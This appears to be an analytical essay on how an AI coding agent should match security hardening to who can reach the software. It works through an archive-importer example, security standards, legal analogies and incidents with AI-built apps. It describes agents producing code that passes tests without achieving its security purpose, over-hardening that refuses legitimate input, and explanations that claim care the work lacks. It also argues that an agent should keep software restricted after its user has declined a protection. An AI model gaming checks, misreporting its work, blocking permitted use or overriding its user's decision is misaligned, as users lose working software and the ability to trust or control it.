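An engineer at a waterworks might run the same importer alone, on a computer that isn't connected to the internet. She uses it to import archives of settings from equipment suppliers, then loads the settings into the machines that treat the water. She imports only 12 archives a year. If one in 100,000 is harmful, *n* over five years is 0.0006. If a takeover could do $50 million of damage, the expected loss is $30,000. After the $10 check it is still $1,500, so her importer should have isolation too, even though she receives far fewer outside archives than the laptop's owner.

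Courts have reached similar conclusions about unlikely accidents. In 1966 the Privy Council in London heard an Australian appeal about a fire that started after a ship spilled oil in Sydney Harbour. The chance of a fire had been very small, but the court held that a reasonable person would guard against even a small risk when the possible harm was great enough.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone can bring an input into the set by imagining a large enough disaster. The harm has to be one the artifact could cause with its permissions, and the input needs a real route to the artifact. The waterworks computer meets both conditions, but a script that only renames the engineer's holiday photos on another computer does not, even if she works at the same plant.

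### Two published schemes

#### OWASP's verification standard

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of security requirements for web applications and services. Version 5.0, released in May 2025, sorts the requirements into three cumulative levels. According to arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, Level 1 contains about 20 percent of the requirements, Level 2 adds about 50 percent and Level 3 adds the remaining 30 percent.

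OWASP's *ASVS の使い方*, a Japanese translation of the chapter on using the standard, explains that the working group assigned levels based on how much each requirement reduces risk and how much work it takes to implement. Level 1 contains basic defences against common attacks that don't depend on another flaw. Level 2 covers less common attacks or more complicated protections. Level 3 mostly adds more layers of defence, or protections that are useful but difficult to build.

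The working group also limited Level 1 to about 70 requirements, because organisations faced with the earlier list of about 120 tended to give up or implement only part of it. It removed some requirements altogether, and SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0* gives four examples. The group marked two as incorrect. The third, which told developers to wipe sensitive data from memory after use, was impractical in most cases, and the fourth, about allowing every printable character in passwords, had too little effect on security.

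This supports comparing benefit with cost, but exposure plays little part in the levels. OWASP leaves each organisation to choose a level according to how sensitive its application is and what users expect. A start-up that collects little sensitive data might be content with Level 1, while a bank would find it hard to justify less than Level 3 for online banking. The choice therefore depends mainly on potential harm. *How the OWASP Application Security Verification Standard Helps Improve Software Security*, by the security company Centraleyes, adds exposure to external users to the factors an organisation should consider.

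People also disagree about what Level 1 means. arc42 describes it as a minimum for any web application. Yardeni (2026), in *What's New in ASVS v5*, explains that the levels are now relative to risk and no longer represent minimum, standard and advanced baselines. She belongs to the working group, so her account is the better guide to what the group intended.

#### IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, such as the equipment in the waterworks. It comes from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA). Its security levels describe the attacker, as PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* sets out. Level 0 requires no protection. OT Security Notes (2026) gives typical attackers for the other four, which correspond roughly to kinds of input the importer might meet:

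| Level | Whom or what it protects against | Closest input for the importer |
|---|---|---|
| SL 1 | Accidents and casual misuse | Damaged archives and a colleague's mistakes |
| SL 2 | Deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills | Known attack patterns |
| SL 3 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist skills | Tailored attacks by organised criminals |
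| SL 4 | Attackers with sophisticated means and high resources | Tailored attacks by states |

Engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar risks. They give each zone a target level based on threat and risk, as IEC explains. The software company itemis stresses that engineers shouldn't apply one level to the whole plant. The waterworks could therefore set a higher target for the computer that controls treatment than for the one that prints the staff rota.

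The series supports the idea that different settings call for protection against different attackers. But its levels scale with an attacker's means, not with how often attacks occur, so two zones can have the same target level even if one is attacked every week and the other once in twenty years. The risk assessment behind the target has to account for that difference.

### Building everything as if it were public

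An organisation could skip the estimates and build everything to withstand the public internet. Owners misjudge exposure, as the open Grok Build apps showed, and they change it without telling whoever wrote the code. Agents also copy code from private tools into public ones. Hardening everything would protect people from all these mistakes, and an agent can write many protections in minutes.

A modest version already has industry support. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends SL 2 as the minimum for industrial control systems, because SL 1 covers only coincidental or casual access and misuse. The institute represents plant owners, suppliers and certification bodies, and runs a certification programme based on the 62443 series.

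Suppose the team tool has a 5 percent chance of becoming public each year and then stays public. On average, it will spend about seven months of its five years on the open internet. Even with the $10 check in place, that exposure adds about $2,000 to the tool's expected loss. Isolation costs $1,000, so it is now worth adding, even though the tool seemed not to need it.

The rule can account for a change of exposure, because *n* covers the artifact's whole life and should include inputs that arrive after the change. A tool that somebody can make public with one click therefore needs more protection than one that would have to be rewritten first. Hardening all software uniformly ignores this difference. It also lacks a single standard, since a public restaurant menu and a public banking site need very different protections.

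Somebody also has to decide which requirements apply. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) distinguishes agents that can't build a protection from agents that had to guess whether it was required. It hypothesizes that giving the agent the applicable requirements makes its code more secure without any change to the model. If this is right, listing requirements could protect many programs with little effort. But a list written for public services would require accounts, password resets and upload limits even for a script that one person runs on her own files.

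### When hardening does harm

Each of those features takes time to build and test, and can contain flaws. Adding a login to a one-person script creates a new form for attackers to try and a password the owner could lose. Centraleyes warns that teams that default to Level 2 everywhere "to be safe" create unnecessary friction in low-risk applications.

Agents sometimes introduce new flaws while trying to fix old ones. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 cases in which an agent's code passed the checks but failed to achieve the security purpose of the task. In 52 of them (30.6 percent), the repair introduced a new vulnerability. Extra security work therefore isn't automatically safe, though this figure is a share of failures and doesn't show how often repairs in general make things worse.

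Hardening can also break what the user asked for. An agent might protect the importer by refusing any file name that contains two dots in a row. That would stop `../app/start.py`, but it would also refuse a harmless document called `minutes..final.pdf`. Checking where the file would be written handles both names correctly. Likewise, refusing all links in archives would suit the importer but would stop a backup tool from restoring links.

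*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) describes a method meant to avoid this problem. Before the agent writes the code, the system finalises a set of tests that the agent can't see, covering both ordinary behaviour and attacks. The agent is told to treat a list of weaknesses as possible concerns, not as reasons to change the required behaviour. In one example, the agent's first version of a logging function worked for ordinary messages but kept line breaks, which an attacker could use to forge log entries. The attack tests can reveal this flaw, and the functional tests can reveal whether a repair damages ordinary messages. Code that passes both may still have flaws that the tests don't cover.

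The extra work is a good reason to leave out some protections, but people can exaggerate it, and a breach may harm someone other than the person who skipped the work. The argument for matching protections to exposure is strongest when a protection takes a lot of work and weakest when it takes only a few lines of code.

Several inexpensive protections suit the importer in all four settings:

- It checks where each file would land before writing it.
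- It unpacks into a temporary folder and moves the documents only when everything has succeeded.
- It limits the unpacked size and number of files, with a setting the owner can change.
- It runs without permission to change its own code.
- It treats file names as plain text when it displays them or passes them to a database or another program.

These measures all help with accidents as well as attacks. The temporary folder protects against an interrupted download, the size limit prevents a full disk, and the permission setting would have protected `start.py` from the colleague's faulty backup script. They are therefore useful even if the owner has misjudged her exposure. Accounts, isolation and expert reviews take more time or money and mainly protect against attackers, so whether they are worthwhile depends much more on who can reach the importer.

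### Where the set ends for public services

A public service has no obvious strongest attack to prepare for. One attacker may simply try a known file name, another may be a criminal with a month to work on the attack, and another may be a state that can buy undiscovered flaws or bribe the hosting company's staff. If the public importer must survive everyone who can reach it, almost no public software is good enough.

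But an attacker's ability to reach the importer doesn't by itself justify spending a month on it. A state could defeat a restaurant's upload page, but the expected number of times it will try is close to zero. A newspaper's page for leaked documents may look the same and receive less traffic, yet a state might pay a great deal to identify its users, who could go to prison. Both *n* and *h* are much higher for the newspaper, so tailored attacks by a state belong in its set and not in the restaurant's.

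For a given service, an input is outside the set if the further protection needed to handle it would cost more than the loss it would prevent. Suppose the public importer already has the $10 check and the $1,000 isolation, which has cut the harm of a takeover from $20,000 to $2,000. An expert review costs $10,000 and would halve the number of successful attacks. That would prevent less than $500 of expected loss, so attacks that only such a review would find are outside the set. If the importer stored medical records, and a takeover would do $1 million of harm despite the isolation, the same review would prevent more than $200,000 of expected loss and would be worthwhile.

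This comparison shows whether a protection is worth having, but it doesn't justify spending the whole expected loss on security. Under the assumptions of a model by the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, the best total investment is at most about 37 percent of the loss expected without that investment, or roughly $7,400 for an expected loss of $20,000. Earlier protections tend to prevent more harm per dollar than later ones, so the last part of the budget usually prevents very little harm.

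Yardeni recommends that developers record which inputs the software must handle before anyone writes code. They list each risk as one the service will handle or one the business knowingly accepts. Her example is a service that sends six-digit login codes by text message or email. It has to withstand people who guess codes, predict them or reuse old ones. The business accepts the risk that a thief might take over the customer's phone number or email account, which the service can't control.

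Listing a risk as one to handle doesn't ensure that the protection works. In Yardeni's demonstration, the service was supposed to allow only five wrong codes. When many guesses arrived at once, it allowed 47 out of 50, because it checked the count for each guess before the others had increased it. A tester who entered codes one at a time would have seen the limit work. Anyone can send simultaneous requests to a public service, so this attack belongs among the inputs the service must handle, even though it takes some thought.

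No agent could have planned for the specific fault in Python's protection for tar archives before it was discovered. But an agent building a public upload page could have foreseen that some protection would eventually fail, and unpacking archives in isolation would have limited the damage.

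## What an agent owes when it does not know the exposure

An agent can't weigh the downsides of a protection against the expected loss unless it has some idea who will be able to reach the importer. How much it knows about this depends on the request and the project.

Sometimes the user says where the importer will run: "Our customers will send us their archives through this page." That is good evidence of her plans, but many owners have believed their apps were private when outsiders could open them.

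If the owner doesn't say whether strangers will be able to reach the software, the project may still contain signs that they will, such as a domain name, a command that publishes the code, or a sign-up page. Agents read project files anyway, so looking for these signs takes little extra work. A sign-up page suggests that the owner expects users she doesn't know, but a web page alone is weak evidence because many private tools have one.

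And sometimes nothing shows it. "Write a program that unpacks an archive and lists the documents" could describe any of the importers.

### Four responses

The agent can ask the user, build for the wider exposure, restrict the importer so that fewer people can reach it, or state its limits when delivering it. It can also combine these.

| What the agent knows | Ask | Build for the wider exposure | Restrict | State the limits |
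|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user said where it will run | About gaps, such as who may see which documents | If she said it will be public | If she said it will be private | Say what must change if her plans do |
| The task shows it | If the signs conflict with what she said | If the signs point to strangers | Until she is ready to publish | Not a substitute for protection |
| Nothing shows it | If the answer would change expensive work | Inexpensive protections only | By default | Explain the restriction |

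If the user said that customers will upload archives, the agent has to build a page that can safely handle files from strangers. Limiting the page to her own computer would defeat its purpose, and advising her to keep it off the internet would contradict her request. If she said that only she will use it, the agent can help ensure that by making the page refuse connections from other machines.

When there are conflicting signs about who will be able to reach the software, the agent should ask. Suppose a user says her importer is "just for the three of us", but the project's publishing command puts it at an address that anyone can open. The agent should point this out before running the command, because she may not know it.

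#### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the importer already has the $10 check on file names. Nothing shows its exposure, and the agent estimates a 10 percent chance that it will be public and a 90 percent chance that it will be a team tool. In the earlier example, the remaining expected loss was about $12,000 for a public service and $20 for a team tool. Isolation costs $1,000 and prevents nine-tenths of that loss. If answering a question takes $5 of the user's time, and she answers correctly, the agent's choices compare as follows:

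| Choice | Expected cost, including remaining losses |
|---|---|
| Leave isolation out without asking | About $1,220 |
| Build isolation without asking | About $1,120 |
| Ask, and build isolation only if the importer will be public | About $240 |

Asking is by far the best choice here, even though the agent thinks public use is unlikely. The agent has no reason to ask about the $10 check, because it is worth including in all four settings.

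The user also has to be able to answer the agent's question. Most people who need the agent's help can't answer "What is your threat model?", so the agent can instead ask "Will anyone outside your team open this page or send you files for it?", which the user can probably answer.

#### Restricting by default

An agent that works unattended may have nobody to ask, but it can still restrict the importer. A server program can be set to listen on particular network addresses. With `127.0.0.1`, it accepts connections only from its own computer, while `0.0.0.0` makes it listen on every network the computer has joined. The agent can choose `127.0.0.1` and prevent the importer from starting on `0.0.0.0` until the owner has set up a login.

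The database program Redis has worked in a similar way since 2016. If its owner has set neither a password nor a specific address, it answers only programs on the same machine and sends any others an error message explaining how to change this.

The owner will notice a restriction like this, which is an advantage over a missing protection. When she can't open the importer from her phone, she has to decide who should have access, whereas nothing would alert her to a missing check on file names. But she may just tell an agent to "make it work on my phone", and the agent may widen the setting without adding any protections. The restriction also doesn't protect her from a maliciously crafted archive that she imports herself, so the importer should still include the protections that are easy to add.

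#### When a stated limit is enough

Suppose the agent warns an experienced developer that this version of the importer has no upload limits, and that she shouldn't open it to people outside the team until she adds some limits. She controls who can reach the importer, understands the warning and can follow it. If the agent has also put the warning beside the setting that opens the importer to the internet, she will see it when she goes to change that setting. The agent has then done enough about upload limits, at least for a tool that she said was internal.

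The owner of a small restaurant gets a different message: "Review your row-level security policies before production." She doesn't know what a policy is, or whether sending the link to her customers counts as production. The app looks finished, so she sends the link. The agent has warned her but left her with a review she can't do, and the customers whose details are in the database never saw the warning.

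Stating a limit is therefore enough only if the person told about it can judge it, act on it, and protect people who were never told. Even then, fixing the problem is much better if the fix takes only ten lines of code. For the restaurant's app, the agent should write the access rules itself, test them by requesting another customer's record, and leave the app private if the test fails.

### "The user asked only for function"

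Suppose somebody attacks the importer and overwrites `start.py`. One defence of the agent is that the user asked for a program that imports documents, and the importer does that. She could have mentioned security, and in experiments a one-sentence reminder has made some agents' work considerably more secure. Agents also annoy users when they add features nobody requested.

Buyers and sellers usually understand a request to cover more than it spells out, contrary to what the defence assumes. Under Britain's Sale of Goods Act 1979, if a buyer makes a particular purpose known to a business "expressly or by implication", the goods must be reasonably fit for it, unless the buyer doesn't rely, or can't reasonably rely, on the seller's skill or judgement. The act doesn't govern what an agent owes a user, but its distinctions are useful here. A user who asks for a public upload page implies that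 strangers will send it files, and a user who can't read code relies almost completely on the agent's judgement.

The defence is much stronger if the user is an expert who dictated the design, or if the agent offered a protection and she declined it. Her refusal is enough when only her own files are at risk, but she has less right to accept the risk for customers whose contracts the importer stores. The agent can still build what she asked for, but it should tell her that her decision affects those customers and keep the importer restricted until she has dealt with the risk to them.

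### "The attacker chose to do it"

Another defence is that the attacker caused the damage. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined how courts and ordinary people trace harm to its cause. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are dying and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it.

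Under Hart and Honoré's general principle, a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who means to exploit the situation normally breaks the causal chain between the first person's conduct and the harm. An act done under threat, by accident or without understanding the situation doesn't break it in the same way. On this account, the homemade backup script resembles the breeze and the attacker resembles the man with the petrol.

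They also recognised that a person may be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, even if he didn't cause the harm himself. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper, left the front door unlocked and stayed away for about two hours. A thief walked in and stole jewellery. England's Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because he had a duty to guard against theft.

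The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, gives a similar rule. If conduct is negligent because someone else may take advantage of it, that person's act doesn't release the negligent party from liability, even if the act is a crime. Otherwise, someone who had a duty to lock a door would not be liable when an intruder came through it, even though the duty was meant to keep intruders out.

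#### Does foreseeability carry over?

The decorator's case resembles that of the public importer. The agent accepted the work, knew or could have known that strangers would send archives, and left out a precaution that takes a few lines of code. If the decorator should have locked the door, there is little reason to excuse the agent merely because a criminal exploited its omission.

But foreseeing a crime isn't enough to create a duty to prevent it. People can predict burglaries in their street, but the law doesn't generally require them to guard their neighbours' houses. The decorator had a duty because he had a contract with the householder, and the householder's wife had left him in charge of the house. The agent's relationship with its user is similarly close, especially if nobody else reads the code. Its relationship with a customer whose contract is in the database is more distant,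 although the customer may suffer most. A manufacturer can owe care to people it has never met, so distance alone doesn't rule out a duty to the customer.

What the agent could foresee also depends on what it knew. If the user asked for a script to run on her laptop with her own old scans, and somebody else published it two years later, the agent is less to blame for an attack, because that person removed the protection of private use. The defence that the agent could not have foreseen the attack is weak for a crafted file name on a public upload page, but much stronger for an attack using an undiscovered fault in Python, which nobody could have planned for.

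This is only an analogy. Courts hold people and companies liable, not software, and the rule about third parties doesn't settle which company, if any, would pay.

### "Someone else is responsible"

The companies that host AI-built apps have usually defended themselves by pointing to the people who publish them.

#### What the platforms said

Three platforms complained to Axios about how Red Access reported its search in May 2026. Replit's chief executive said his company had received only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. Lovable said the report it received lacked the addresses and technical details it needed to investigate. Base44 said Red Access had deliberately withheld the addresses, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. It added that a publicly accessible app, like a public web page, is not evidence of a breach.

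A platform can change its default settings without a list of app addresses, even though it can't repair an individual app it can't identify, and some owners do want visitors.

Lovable had earlier denied that missing database rules were a flaw in its product. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's record of the flaw, marks it as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. After Crissy Field's much larger scan in 2026, Lovable called the matter a known, industry-wide problem with configuring Supabase, according to Cybernews. That claim has some support. The security company UpGuard examined about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase and found 16,326 databases with tables that outsiders could read. Still, the fact that others make the same mistake doesn't excuse an app builder for making it in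 its own product.

*The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Lovable wrote in 2025 that it was "not yet where we want to be" on security. In 2026 a researcher found that a free account could read other users' source code and chats. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* says the company first denied any breach because the data belonged to projects marked public. Lovable then accepted that users had understandably taken "public" to mean the published app, not the conversation that produced it. Even with the label, these owners couldn't tell who would see their data.

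Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok* reports that SpaceXSI defended its publishing process and that Grok's account on X called an article about the findings "incorrect", saying they concerned the app builder on grok.com, not Grok Build. The product's name did not affect who could open the apps. SpaceXSI took down its own employees' 24 apps but not those of other organisations, according to the researchers cited by Cybernews.

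Part of the Grok problem was that each address had its random words in the host name, which DNS databases record. Google puts the random part of its sharing links in the path, which those databases don't capture, as IBTimes UK explains. Creators could have chosen a stricter sharing setting, but only the company could move the words out of the host name.

#### Lovable's terms

Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 15 August, make customers "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output". Lovable's *Terms of Service* (2025) contain the same clause. Under the newer terms, customers are also responsible for the apps they build and deploy. Lovable doesn't guarantee that its services will be secure, and it tells customers not to rely on the output without independent review and testing.

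The terms limit Lovable's total liability, as far as the law allows, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Someone who paid $25 a month could recover at most $300. Customers also agree not to enter sensitive data such as government identifiers, unless their plan or a separate agreement permits it. The owner of the database with more than 1,000 passport records may have broken the terms, but the passport holders had no say in them.

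Terms like these divide legal risk between the company and its customers, but they don't give a customer the skill to do the review she has accepted responsibility for.

#### Whether customers can find the flaw

Dor Zvi, the chief executive of Red Access, told Axios that it isn't feasible to "educate the whole world around security". He said his mother builds apps with Lovable, and he doubts she will think about which users should have which permissions. Albergotti similarly says that inexperienced users may not know how to ask AI models for advice.

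Automatic scans help only if they test the right thing. Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, objected in 2025 that Lovable's scanner checked whether an app had any row-level security rule, not whether the rule was correct. A rule that lets everyone read every row would pass such a scan. Tangermann, in *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With “Vibe Coding”*, quotes Palmer as saying that the scanner gives users a false sense of security. Lovable may have improved it since.

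TechRadar describes a later case in which a Lovable app's access check was reversed, so that it turned away people who had logged in. The flaw affected more than 18,000 people. Lovable replied that it offers a free scan before publication and that developers choose whether to act on the results. That answer is fair only if the developer understands the results.

An owner's carelessness doesn't reduce the agent's responsibility. Each party could prevent different mistakes. The owner knows whose documents she stores and whom she wants to admit. The platform sets the defaults and designs the addresses. The agent writes the access rules, which often nobody else reads, and can test them. It may leave a protection to someone else only if that person can provide it, and a clause in the platform's terms doesn't show that the restaurant owner can.

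### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of manufacturers

For some products, the law now limits how far a company can pass this work to its customers. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages:

- *11 June 2026*: the rules on the bodies that assess products began to apply.
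- *11 September 2026*: manufacturers had to start reporting severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.
- *11 December 2027*: the remaining requirements apply, including those on design.

The act requires manufacturers to assess a product's risks based on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use the manufacturer specifies, and its *reasonably foreseeable use*, meaning what people are likely to do with it, intended or not. The assessment must also consider the conditions of use, such as the environment the product runs in and what it has to protect, and how long people will probably use it. These factors are close to exposure, harm and time, the quantities in the rule for the perturbation set.

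Based on that assessment, the manufacturer must limit the product's attack surface, including its external interfaces, and normally ship it with secure default settings. A company selling the office importer would struggle to justify an administration page that accepts connections from anywhere if customers need the page only on the server itself.

A label such as "for internal use only" describes the intended purpose, but the manufacturer still has to consider other foreseeable uses. The European Union act separately defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Manufacturers must tell users about known or foreseeable circumstances, including such misuse, that may create significant security risks. Stating these limits does not replace secure design, because the act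 requires both.

#### Whom the act binds

The act applies to products that businesses supply on the EU market, whether paid or free, if their intended or reasonably foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. Medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation products are covered by their own EU rules instead. Most duties under the act fall on the manufacturer, meaning the person or company that develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Importers and distributors have some duties too.

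A company that sells the importer for offices to install would be its manufacturer, even if an agent wrote every line. The laptop's owner would not be, because she isn't supplying her script to anyone. The public upload page may also fall outside the act, because a website or online service is generally covered only if it supports a product's functions, as the server behind a phone app does. The most exposed version of the importer might therefore not have to meet these requirements, although other laws, such as those on data protection, may apply.

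The act places no duties on the agent and isn't a measure of its conduct. A manufacturer could break the law by selling code from an agent that made sensible decisions with the information it had, and an agent could do careless work on a private script that no regulator will examine.

### Judging the artifact and judging the agent

The software and the inputs it will receive determine whether the importer is good enough for its setting. Judging the agent's conduct also requires looking at what it knew, what it could easily have found out and what it did in response. The two judgements often agree, but an agent can act well and still build an inadequate importer, or act badly and build an adequate one.

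Suppose the user says the importer is for her laptop. The agent checks file names, limits the importer to local connections, and tells her plainly that it has no accounts or upload limits. A year later she hires someone to put it online, and he removes the connection restriction without adding accounts or upload limits. Within a week, a stranger fills the disk. The importer is now defective as a public service and needs repair, but the first agent's decision was reasonable. If she had asked an agent to publish it, that agent would have had new information and a duty to reconsider the decision.

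Luck can also hide careless work. Python's function for unpacking tar archives uses the safer `data` setting by default starting with version 3.14. If an agent calls the function without choosing a setting or considering where the archives come from, the same importer will be safer on 3.14 than on 3.13.

Hidden attacks, like those in the security benchmarks, can reveal the difference between these two importers but not whether the agent made a good decision. To judge the decision, an evaluator needs the record of the work, which shows whether the agent read the publishing settings, what it asked and what it told the user. A written explanation isn't conclusive, since an agent can mention archives from strangers and then do nothing about them. The evaluator can also repeat the task with a different Python version or archive format. An agent that understood the problem should protect the importer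 each time, while one that was lucky will probably fail when the default changes.
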